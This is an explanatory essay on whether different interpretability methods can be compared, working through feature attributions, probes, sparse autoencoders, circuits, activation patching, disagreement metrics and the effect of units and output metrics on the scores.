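# Can the outputs of different interpretability methods be compared?

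## What interpretability methods report, and three ways to compare reports

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. A neural network's millions or billions of numerical weights are set by training rather than written by hand, so anyone who wants the reasons for a particular output has to work them out afterwards. Some methods score each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, while others identify parts of the network itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects the first family to the question of why a model made one particular decision, and the second to the question of how it solves a general class of problems. Two methods applied to the same model often give different results, which does not by itself show that either is wrong.

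*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score input features, compares two explanations of the same prediction. The model, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), has a single input and outputs about 0.993 at x = 1. Gradient times input multiplies the slope at x = 1 by the value of x and gives 0.034, so by this score the input hardly matters. Integrated Gradients accumulates the slope from x = 0 to x = 1 and gives 0.993, which attributes the entire output to the input.

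Both numbers are correct. The slope at x = 1 is 5e^(−5), or 0.034, and the function climbs by 0.993 between 0 and 1. It rises steeply near zero and is almost flat by the time x reaches 1. The figure 0.034 is accurate as the local slope, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that setting x to zero would barely change the output. Sarpong and Commey write that Integrated Gradients "repairs" the problem, which is true for someone who wanted the total change from zero, though someone who wanted the slope had no problem to begin with.

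### Scores for input features

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature or internal component, saying how much each contributed to an output. To see how the main methods divide credit, it takes a function with two inputs:

f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + x1·x2, at the input (1, 2)

The output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. The last term is an interaction: how much x1 adds depends on x2.

The gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the other stays fixed. At this input, the rates are 3 + x2 = 5 and −2 + x1 = −1, so the gradient is (5, −1).

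Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives (5·1, −1·2) = (5, −2). Each number is what the feature would contribute if the slope at this input stayed the same down to zero. The slope does stay the same for a linear function, but not for this one, and the scores add up to 3 although the output is 1.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the method averages each feature's slope along the straight line of points (α, 2α), as α goes from 0 to 1, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature. The slope for x1 is 3 + 2α, which averages 4, and x1 changes by 1, so its score is 4. The slope for x2 is −2 + α, which averages −1.5, and x2 changes by 2, so its score is −3. The scores add up to f(1, 2) − f(0, 0) = 1. They always add up to the difference in output between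 the input and the baseline, because accumulating the slope along a path gives the total change between its ends.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To score features, the method adds them one at a time, credits each with the change in output it causes, and averages over all possible orders. With absent features set to zero, the outputs are f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 3, f(0, 2) = −4 and f(1, 2) = 1. If x1 is added first, it gets 3 and x2 gets −2. If x2 is added first, it gets −4 and x1 gets 5. The averages are (4, −3). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, for a fixed choice of what the model outputs when features are missing, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the difference between the output with all features present and the output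 with none, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises or stays the same.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a model near the input with a simple linear model. It switches features off in various combinations, records the outputs, and fits the linear model to them, giving more weight to the combinations closest to the original input. The coefficients of the fit are the scores. If each switched-off feature halves the weight, the weights are 1, ½ and ¼, and the best fit in the running example has coefficients of about 4.33 and −2.67. Lundberg and Lee showed that such a regression returns exact Shapley values under one particular weighting, but not with LIME's usual choices, which are rules of thumb.

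| Method | x1 | x2 | What the scores stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | −1 | Rate of change at the input |
| Gradient times input | 5 | −2 | Contribution if that rate held down to zero |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 4 | −3 | Share of the change along a straight path from zero |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 4 | −3 | Average change on joining, over all orders |
| LIME, weights 1, ½, ¼ | 4.33 | −2.67 | Coefficients of a weighted linear fit |

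All of these are correct computations. Most of the difference between the scores comes from the interaction term, which is worth 2 at this input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values split it evenly, giving 1 to each feature. Gradient times input credits the full 2 to both features, which is why its scores add up to too much. The match between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also depends on this function. If the interaction had been x1²·x2, Integrated Gradients would have given two thirds of it to x1, and Shapley values would have given half.

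Without the interaction, every method in the table except the plain gradient returns (3, −4). *GRANITE* (2026) builds a remedy on an analysis that traces disagreement among feature-based methods to interactions and correlations between features. It divides the input space into regions where one or the other has little influence, so that the explanations within a region agree. This works for methods that vary or remove features, but it can't resolve every disagreement. The model that opened this section has only one feature, so it has no interactions or correlations, yet two methods differed on it by 0.96. A curved function is enough to cause disagreement when one method takes the slope at a single point.

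### Scores for what is inside the model

A neural network computes in layers, and the numbers that pass between layers are its activations. Three families of method work on these.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. They report the probe's accuracy as a measure of how easily the property can be decoded from that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the decoded information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later computation depending on it.

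A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and its value on a given word is how much of that direction the SAE uses to reconstruct the activation. This value measures how strongly the feature is present, not how much it influences the model's output. A feature often has a plain-English label, which a language model can draft from the passages where the feature is most active. A good label predicts when the feature will be active on new text.

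A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. They often score its parts by activation patching, in which they replace what a component computes with the value it takes on another input, let the rest of the model run, and measure the change in some metric. A common metric uses logits, the model's raw scores for possible outputs before conversion to probabilities. One automated procedure, ACDC, patches connections one by one, discards those whose effect falls below a threshold, and keeps the rest as the circuit.

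Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse decoding with influence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a probe on one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer causes the refusal, because earlier layers could encode something else that causes both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects. To test whether the layer has an effect, a researcher has to replace its activations and measure the refusal rate. A probe could therefore score highly on a layer where patching has no effect, without either result being wrong.

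### Target quantity and specification

The target quantity of a method is the exact quantity it should compute or estimate. Joshi and colleagues use the statisticians' terms, calling this quantity the estimand and the procedure that estimates it the estimator. A specification is the set of choices that fixes a target quantity: the output measured, the unit of analysis, the baseline, the path or perturbation, the treatment of signs, and the aggregation. For Integrated Gradients in the running example, the output is the value of f, the units are single features, the baseline is the point (0, 0), the path is a straight line, signs are kept, and the scores are for one input, with no averaging over others. Changing any of these choices may change the scores even if the model stays the same.

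We can use those two terms to distinguish two situations that look alike on the page. In the first, two methods estimate the same quantity. Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets, so people estimate the values when d is large. Some sample random orders of arrival, while others use Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression on a sample of subsets. In the running example, a sampler that drew only the order with x1 first would return (3, −2), and one that drew only the order with x2 first would return (5, −4). Both estimates have a definite error because the exact value is (4, −3), and both would approach that value with more samples.

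In the other situation, the quantities differ. The gradient, (5, −1), is not an estimate of (4, −3), so more computing will not bring it closer to that value.

A number that correctly measures one quantity can be a poor estimate of another. Testing connections one at a time is slow, so researchers who look for circuits often use a shortcut called edge attribution patching. It multiplies the gradient at each connection by the difference between the connection's values on the two inputs. Barez and colleagues explain that this produces every score from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The formula is gradient times input with a different reference point, but it is used to estimate the patching effect. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, with zero as the replacement value, it returns 0.034, while actually replacing x has an effect of 0.993. The 0.034 is correct as a slope,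 but as an estimate of the patching effect it is too low by a factor of nearly thirty.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists both problems among its failure modes. Estimation error covers variation across random seeds, datasets and settings, along with missing statistical corrections. A mismatch between estimand and claim means measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. The paper also describes non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well. Circuits are prone to this because networks often contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Two teams could agree on the whole specification, make no errors, and still find different circuits. Different answers about the same target therefore imply an error for Shapley values, which are unique under a fixed specification, but not always for circuits.

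*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) attributes disagreement among attribution methods to their different mathematical objectives rather than to measurement noise. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". That seems slightly too strong. In the running example, gradient times input gives x1 a score of 5 and Integrated Gradients gives it 4, and the gap of 1 is exactly half the interaction term. Someone who knows both specifications can learn something about the model from the gap, but can't conclude from it that one of the methods failed.

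### Three kinds of comparison

A value comparison compares two numbers, such as 5 and 4. It can show an error only if both numbers have the same target quantity, which means they match on every item of the specification. If a method samples, the comparison also requires a rough estimate of the sampling error. Sarpong and Commey propose first confirming that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing baselines and the treatment of absent features, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. They propose reporting a substantive disagreement only if all of that matches.

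An ordinal comparison keeps the order or the signs of the scores and discards their size. It doesn't need a common scale, but it still needs a shared target. Both lists must score the same units for the same output, and a reversed order shows an error only if the two methods should have ranked by the same thing. In the running example, every method in the table gives x1 a positive score and x2 a negative one, and ranks x1 above x2 by absolute size. If the input moves to (1, 4), gradient times input gives (7, −4), while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give (5, −6), so the top feature depends on the method even though all the scores are correctly computed. Similarly, probe accuracy can rank a model's layers by how decodable a property is, and patching effects can rank them by how much each layer matters to the output, so the two rankings need not agree.

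An indirect comparison leaves the scores unchanged and applies the same test to each method's output, such as removing the features it ranks highest or checking whether it recovers a rule that researchers planted in the model. Of the three kinds of comparison, only this one works for outputs with no units in common. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can steer a model with SAEs, circuits or steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour), but judge each by different measures: SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by the change they produce. Using each to steer the same model towards the same behaviour would put all three on one scale.

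Comparing outputs by a test requires two further assumptions. Researchers have to convert each output into a form the test accepts, and a poor score may result from the conversion. For example, a probe's accuracy doesn't identify anything to remove until a researcher decides to erase the direction the probe found. The test also has its own target quantity. Suppose the test at (1, 4) sets each method's top feature to zero and records how far the output moves from its value of −1. Gradient times input selects x1, and the output falls by 7. Integrated Gradients selects x2, and the output rises by 4. Gradient times input wins, but for this function its scores are identical to the effects of zeroing one feature at a time, so the choice of test settled the result in advance.

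## How often methods disagree, and how disagreement is measured

Practitioners who compare explanations mostly look at the order and signs of the scores rather than their size. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often see the methods disagree.

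The interviewers also asked what counts as a disagreement. Of the 25 participants, 21 named a different set of top features, 19 named opposite signs, 18 named a different order among the top features, and 16 named a different relative order of two features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. But 24 said that the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME, for example, returns the coefficients of a linear fit while SHAP (a family of methods that estimate Shapley values) returns shares of a predicted probability. One participant accepted this but still insisted that explanations "should agree on what are the most important features". However, the order of features also depends on the target quantity.

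### Six measures on one example

Krishna and colleagues based six measures of disagreement on these complaints. Suppose two methods explain why a model approved a loan, and we rank the features in each explanation by the absolute size of their scores.

| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.50 | 1 | +5 | 2 |
| Age | +0.40 | 2 | −6 | 1 |
| Debt | −0.30 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
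| Savings | +0.20 | 4 | +4 | 3 |
| Job tenure | +0.10 | 5 | +1 | 5 |

Four of the measures use only the k highest-ranked features of each list. With k = 3, method A's top features are income, age and debt, and method B's are age, income and savings. The other two measures use any set of features the user chooses, which here is all five.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both lists | 0.67 |
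| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appears in both at the same rank with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0.8 |

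Spearman's coefficient for n features is 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Four features differ by one rank and job tenure has the same rank in both lists, so Σd² = 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For pairwise rank agreement, the five features form ten pairs, and the lists order two of them differently: income and age, and debt and savings.

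The same two lists therefore score anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on the measure. Signed rank agreement is the strictest because a feature has to match in both rank and sign. Like rank agreement, it penalises swapping two neighbouring features as much as swapping the first and last. Krishna and colleagues also tried less strict variants and found slightly less disagreement.

Other studies use similar measures. Kendall's tau subtracts the share of reversed pairs from the share of pairs in the same order, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 here. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared top features by the number of distinct features across both top lists, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Average overlap is the mean of feature agreement at every depth from 1 to k, here (0 + 1 + 0.67)/3 = 0.56.

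### How k, the number of features and ties move the numbers

In the loan example, feature agreement is 0 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2, 0.67 at k = 3, and 1 again at k = 4. It must reach 1 once k equals the number of features, however much the two methods differ.

Two methods can also agree by chance. Two random rankings of d features share, on average, a fraction k/d of their top k features. The smallest dataset in Krishna and colleagues' study has seven features, and they set k = 5, so two random rankings would reach a feature agreement of 0.71 on average. They could never fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three. The study counts a feature agreement below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, a threshold barely above chance for this dataset. The chance level of rank agreement is much lower. It is 1/d for any k, which gives 0.14 for seven features and 0.05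 for twenty. The chance level is 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement and 0 for Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's tau.

Random rankings would score about 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, so some published figures are less impressive than they look. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which studies models that summarise news articles, reports a pairwise rank agreement of 0.54 between LIME and attention weights. The best pair of methods in that comparison reached 0.75 by the same measure and 0.64 by Spearman's coefficient.

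One remedy is to report overlap relative to chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) does this for the scores that automated pipelines give to descriptions of a model's internal features. After rewording, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the original ten at up to 44 times the chance level. Changing the text corpus could reduce the overlap to near chance, even though the average scores looked stable.

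Ties cause a less visible problem because they can make the result depend on the order of the columns. Krishna and colleagues' formula for pairwise rank agreement records a 1 if the first feature of a pair is more important and a 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. Suppose method A had given both savings and job tenure a score of zero, while method B ranks savings above job tenure. The formula counts the pair as a disagreement and returns 0.7 if savings comes first in the dataset, but counts it as an agreement and returns 0.8 if job tenure comes first. Gradient times input often produces exact ties in data with many zeros, because it gives a score of zero to every feature whose value is zero.

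Near-ties have a similar effect, since a tiny change in the scores can reverse the order. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), about a system that flags suspicious cloud sessions, reports that LIME and SHAP chose the same top three features in 91.4% of 500 cases. Most of the exceptions involved two features with nearly equal SHAP scores. The 91.4% is hard to interpret because, according to the paper, SHAP's tree explainer doesn't work on the model that LIME explained, so the two lists may describe different models.

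### Agreement by dataset

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (the regression-based estimate of Shapley values), the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For methods that sample, they either increased the number of samples until the results stabilized or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement.

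The researchers used two tables of personal data, a collection of news sentences and a set of photographs. The first table, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants whom a commercial algorithm had rated as low or high risk for reoffending. The second, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants. On each table, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree. They did not apply the gradient-based methods to the two tree models.

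| Dataset | What the methods score | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 columns | Neural network | 14 of 15 method pairs have negative rank correlations on multiple defendants |
| German Credit | 20 columns | Logistic regression, neural network | Lower rank agreement than on COMPAS |
| AG News | Words, with k = 11 | LSTM (a recurrent network) | Rank agreement mostly below 0.1; average rank correlation with other methods 0.273 for LIME, 0.113 for KernelSHAP |
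| ImageNet | Regions of a photograph | ResNet-18 (an image classifier) | LIME and KernelSHAP: rank correlation 0.90, feature agreement 0.95 |
| ImageNet | Single pixels | ResNet-18 | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad: rank correlation 0.001 |

A negative rank correlation means that two methods put the features closer to opposite orders than to the same order. Finding some negative values for 14 of the 15 pairs of methods is good evidence that such reversals happen, but weak evidence of how often. With only seven features, the coefficient varies widely. Its standard deviation between two random orders is 1/√6, or about 0.41. Even a pair of methods with a fairly high average correlation would probably produce some negative values among 1,198 test defendants.

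On the COMPAS dataset, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed with both methods in the second. The first pair computes slopes and the second computes contributions, so agreement depended largely on whether the methods measured the same quantity.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that German Credit produces more disagreement because it has more features. The chance levels support this, since random rank agreement falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with twenty. They also found that the neural network produced similar or greater disagreement compared with the logistic regression. They say this is because complex models make it harder for each method to find "the true explanation". Another possibility is that the methods estimate different quantities, which differ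 more when the model's function is more curved.

The two image results differ by almost the whole scale. The size of the units may be responsible, as the researchers suggest, but the methods also changed. LIME and KernelSHAP, which agreed on regions, both fit a regression to the model's outputs as features are switched off, and the methods that disagreed on pixels are gradient-based.

Sarpong and Commey summarise Krishna and colleagues' study as showing median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. Krishna and colleagues report no such median in their results. They do use 0.50, but as the threshold below which they call a disagreement in rank correlation non-trivial. A single median would also hide the range of correlations, which runs from 0.001 to 0.90.

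### How people chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry; 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the neural network's COMPAS predictions, said how far each pair agreed, and chose which explanation to rely on. In 68% of responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This is not an estimate of how often people see disagreement in practice, because the researchers had picked the examples for high disagreement. (An appendix describes them as the cases with the highest rank correlation, which is presumably a slip.)

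When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation (its theory, its stability or how recent the paper was). Another third were based on intuition about which features ought to matter. Most of the rest were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, as in "I use LIME for structured data". In 38% of cases participants answered "it depends". A few of them said the choice depends on whether one wants a comparison with a baseline or the model's behaviour close to the input, and this seems the best answer available.

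Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements in it. Seven of the 14 resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five (36%) had no clear way to resolve them, and two (14%) turned to other metrics, such as fidelity to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc heuristics or are unsure what to do, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

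### Attention weights and agreement as a test

Some researchers have judged a method by how well it agrees with others. Many language models contain attention layers, which assign a weight to each token (a word or part of a word) when they combine information from a text. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against reading these weights as importance scores, partly because the weights correlated only weakly with gradient times input and with the effect of leaving words out.

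In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether the established methods would pass the same test. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input back through the network) and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They used a BiLSTM (a recurrent network) and DistilBERT (a small transformer) on 500 examples from each of five text-classification datasets. The averages of Kendall's tau below exclude pairs in which one method is built on the other.

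| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with attribution methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the attribution methods slightly better than those methods agreed with one another. Anyone who rejects attention because of its low correlations on this model would also have to reject the attribution methods used as the standard.

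Neely and colleagues conclude that a low correlation between two methods doesn't show that either is wrong. Using agreement as a test assumes that there is one ideal ranking and that better methods come closer to it. If so, at most one of the methods they tested could be near the ideal on the harder tasks. They think it is more likely that a model's behaviour allows many equally faithful rankings. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it isn't obvious which word should rank higher. They write that without a known correct answer, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

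Neely and colleagues also compared Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are both meant to approximate Shapley values. On DistilBERT, the average tau between the two methods ranged from 0.04 to 0.18, depending on the dataset. They conclude only that the methods are not interchangeable. But if both are supposed to estimate the same Shapley values, at least one of them must be a poor estimate.

Kendall's tau can also be low when two explanations look alike. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a film-review sentence in which nearly all the methods highlight roughly the same words, but the average tau is 0.01. This happens because tau gives every pair of words equal weight, including pairs whose order doesn't matter to readers. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the three most important words and order the rest at random. The expected tau is then 0.28 for a text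 of 20 words and 0.03 for a text of 200.

Comparing only the top k words avoids this, but Neely and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose k across models and datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares methods that score training examples rather than input features, reports rank-biased overlap alongside Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. Rank-biased overlap considers the whole list but gives more weight to agreement near the top.

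### Recent measurements

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, studied global importance scores, which rank features for a whole dataset rather than for one prediction. They randomly split each dataset into training and test sets 100 times and compared the methods' top ten features by average overlap. In classification tasks, most pairs of methods scored between 0.2 and 0.3.

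But many of those pairs also involve two different models. A linear support vector machine and a ridge-penalised logistic regression gave the same prediction in 91.7% of cases, but their top features overlapped by only 0.34. Both rankings come from the size of the model's coefficients, so the explanation method hardly differs, and most of the disagreement must come from the models. Shapley values and Epsilon-LRP, applied to the same neural network, overlapped by 0.6. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates the model's effect by applying SHAP to different kinds of model whose predictions agree, and attributes the remaining disagreement to the kind of model.

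The average of 0.2 to 0.3 also combines datasets with very different chance levels. Random top-ten lists would have an average overlap of 0.34 on the dried bean dataset, which has 16 features, but only 0.0004 on the dataset of gene activity in tumours, which has 13,244. An overlap of 0.25 would therefore be below chance for the beans and about 600 times chance for the tumours.

Gan and colleagues also found that many methods, besides agreeing little with each other, don't reproduce their own rankings when the training data changes slightly. On one genetic dataset, rankings from permutation importance with a random forest had an overlap of more than 0.9 across data splits, while the overlap for every other method was below 0.3. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings.

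At the other extreme, *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.989 and 0.996 between feature rankings from two versions of the same method, on two datasets of students' answers. The versions differed only in how they handled the other features when scoring one of them. Even so, the sizes of the scores agreed less well than their order. The rankings are global, so the high correlations don't show that the two versions would agree about any one student.

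### What agreement takes for granted

All these measures return a number for any two ordered lists, even if the lists rank different things, such as layers by probe accuracy and layers by patching effect. *GRANITE* therefore defines disagreement only after fixing which behaviour the explanations describe and whether they score single features or groups. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients can meet both and still measure different quantities.

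High agreement between methods is some evidence that an explanation is robust, particularly when the methods work in different ways. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a practical sign of robustness, comparing LIME with two SHAP methods on data that includes the German Credit dataset. But both SHAP methods estimate Shapley values, so they should agree with each other to some extent even where Shapley values are the wrong quantity for the user's question.

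Methods can also agree on a wrong answer. Take the function f(x1, x2) = 1 − e^(−5·x1) + 0.1·x2 at the input (1, 1). The plain gradient and gradient times input both give (0.034, 0.1). SmoothGrad, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, gives (0.038, 0.1). All three rank x2 first, so every measure in this section would show perfect agreement. Yet setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 0.993, while setting x2 to zero lowers it by only 0.1, so all three methods would mislead someone who wanted to know which feature's removal lowers the output more. Neely and colleagues cite a similar result for real models, a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues in which both LIME and SHAP tended to select a word that contributed nothing as the most relevant one.

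## Units and scales

The values of two scores can be compared only if they are in the same units. Attribution scores are usually reported without units, but each method's formula determines them. A gradient is a change in output divided by a change in input, so it is measured in output units per input unit. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply a slope by an amount of input, which cancels the input unit and leaves output units. Shapley values and LIME's coefficients are also in output units, because switching a feature on or off involves no input unit.

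### Changing the units of an input

Suppose the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + x1·x2, predicts the price of a machine part in dollars from its weight x1 in grams and its thickness x2 in millimetres. At (1, 2) the gradient is 5 dollars per gram and −1 dollar per millimetre. Weight ranks first by absolute size.

Now someone records thickness in centimetres, a unit ten times larger. The same part has x2 = 0.2, and the function becomes 3·x1 − 20·x2 + 10·x1·x2, which predicts the same price as before for every part. Its slope for thickness is −20 + 10 = −10 dollars per centimetre, so the gradient is (5, −10) and thickness now ranks first. Gradient times input still gives thickness 0.2·(−10) = −2 dollars, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still give it −3 dollars.

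Ranking features by their gradients makes sense only if the features share a unit, as pixels do. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where they do. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, which shows that most of the final capital came from the first. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders, even though both inputs are in dollars and the model is linear. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of score and recommends comparing them separately.

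In a trained network, slopes and contributions can be almost uncorrelated. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables. They scored each input's influence on each output at 500 points. The signed correlation between the gradient and methods that weight the gradient by the input was between −0.08 and 0.02. Because the system's equations are known, they could also compute what each kind of score should be for the real system, using one reference for slopes and others for contributions. Each reference correlated best with the methods that share its definition, so judging every method against a single reference would have marked a whole family of methods as wrong.

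A common remedy is to divide each input column by its standard deviation, so that every slope is per standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.5 grams for weight and 4 millimetres for thickness, the gradient becomes (2.5, −4) dollars per standard deviation. In a dataset where the standard deviation of thickness is only 1 millimetre, the gradient becomes (2.5, −1), and weight ranks above thickness. The ranking no longer depends on the units, but it now depends on which other parts are in the dataset.

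Some units also differ in their zero point. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for every degree Celsius. At 20 °C, gradient times input gives 2·20 = 40. In Fahrenheit, the slope is about 1.11 and the reading is 68, which gives 75.6. Gradient times input therefore gives the same result when a unit changes only in size, but not when its zero moves. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 10 °C (50 °F) gives 2·(20 − 10) = 20 in Celsius and 1.11·(68 − 50) = 20 in Fahrenheit.

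A feature's attribution should not depend on its units or zero point, a requirement that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls affine scale invariance. If T replaces feature xi with c·xi + d, for any nonzero c, the scores for input x, baseline x′ and function F must equal those for T(x), T(x′) and F∘T⁻¹, which is F rewritten for the new units. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a path where each feature moves in only one direction, Integrated Gradients is the only one that meets this requirement and also gives interchangeable features equal scores. The guarantee requires converting the baseline along with the input. Software that sets the baseline to zero by default breaks it, because 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures.

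### Logits, probabilities and divergences

Scores in output units are measured in the units of whichever output the researcher chose. When a language model is tested on two possible answers, a natural choice is the logit difference, d, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the other. If the model can give only these two answers, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

When a component adds 2 to the logit difference, the effect on the probability depends heavily on the difference's starting value. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 if the difference starts at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if it starts at 4.

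| Logit difference | Change in logit difference | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | +2 | +0.381 | +0.566 | 0.434 |
| 4 to 6 | +2 | +0.016 | +0.016 | 0.020 |
| 0 to −2 | −2 | −0.381 | −1.434 | 0.434 |

The last column measures how far the whole output distribution moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q adds up P·ln(P/Q) over all possible outputs. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so it can't distinguish the first row from the third. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC procedure, contrasts KL divergence with the change in logit difference, which can be positive or negative.

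Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference when metrics disagree. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, and the logits depend almost linearly on that total. A component that always raises the correct answer's logit by 1 relative to the wrong answer's therefore scores 1 whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on them. They also warn against using a single logit, because adding 1 to every logit changes that metric but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit difference also stays the same, because the added constant cancels.

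This is a good argument for someone studying the mechanism. Someone who cares about the model's behaviour may prefer probabilities, although these can hide changes in behaviour too. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) considers an intervention that raises a probability from 99% to 99.9999%, a change of 9.22 logits but less than one percentage point. The intervention also cuts the chance of any other answer from one in a hundred to one in a million, which matters a great deal if the other answers are dangerous.

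The choice of output can also change how components rank. Logit difference and probability give the same ranking on a single prompt with two possible answers, because the probability always rises with the logit difference, but their rankings can differ when effects are averaged over prompts. Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit difference on a prompt where it starts at 4 and nothing on a prompt where it starts at 0, while component B adds nothing on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second. A has the larger average effect on the logit difference (1 against 0.25), but B has the larger average effect on the probability (0.061 against 0.008).

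In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found a reversal of this kind in the 2019 language model GPT-2 XL. They gave it prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the subject's name, and then restored the original activations at one token and a few layers at a time. They compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens.

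| How the researchers corrupted the subject | Last token relative to middle tokens, by probability | The same, by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the last token matters more by probability and less by logit difference.

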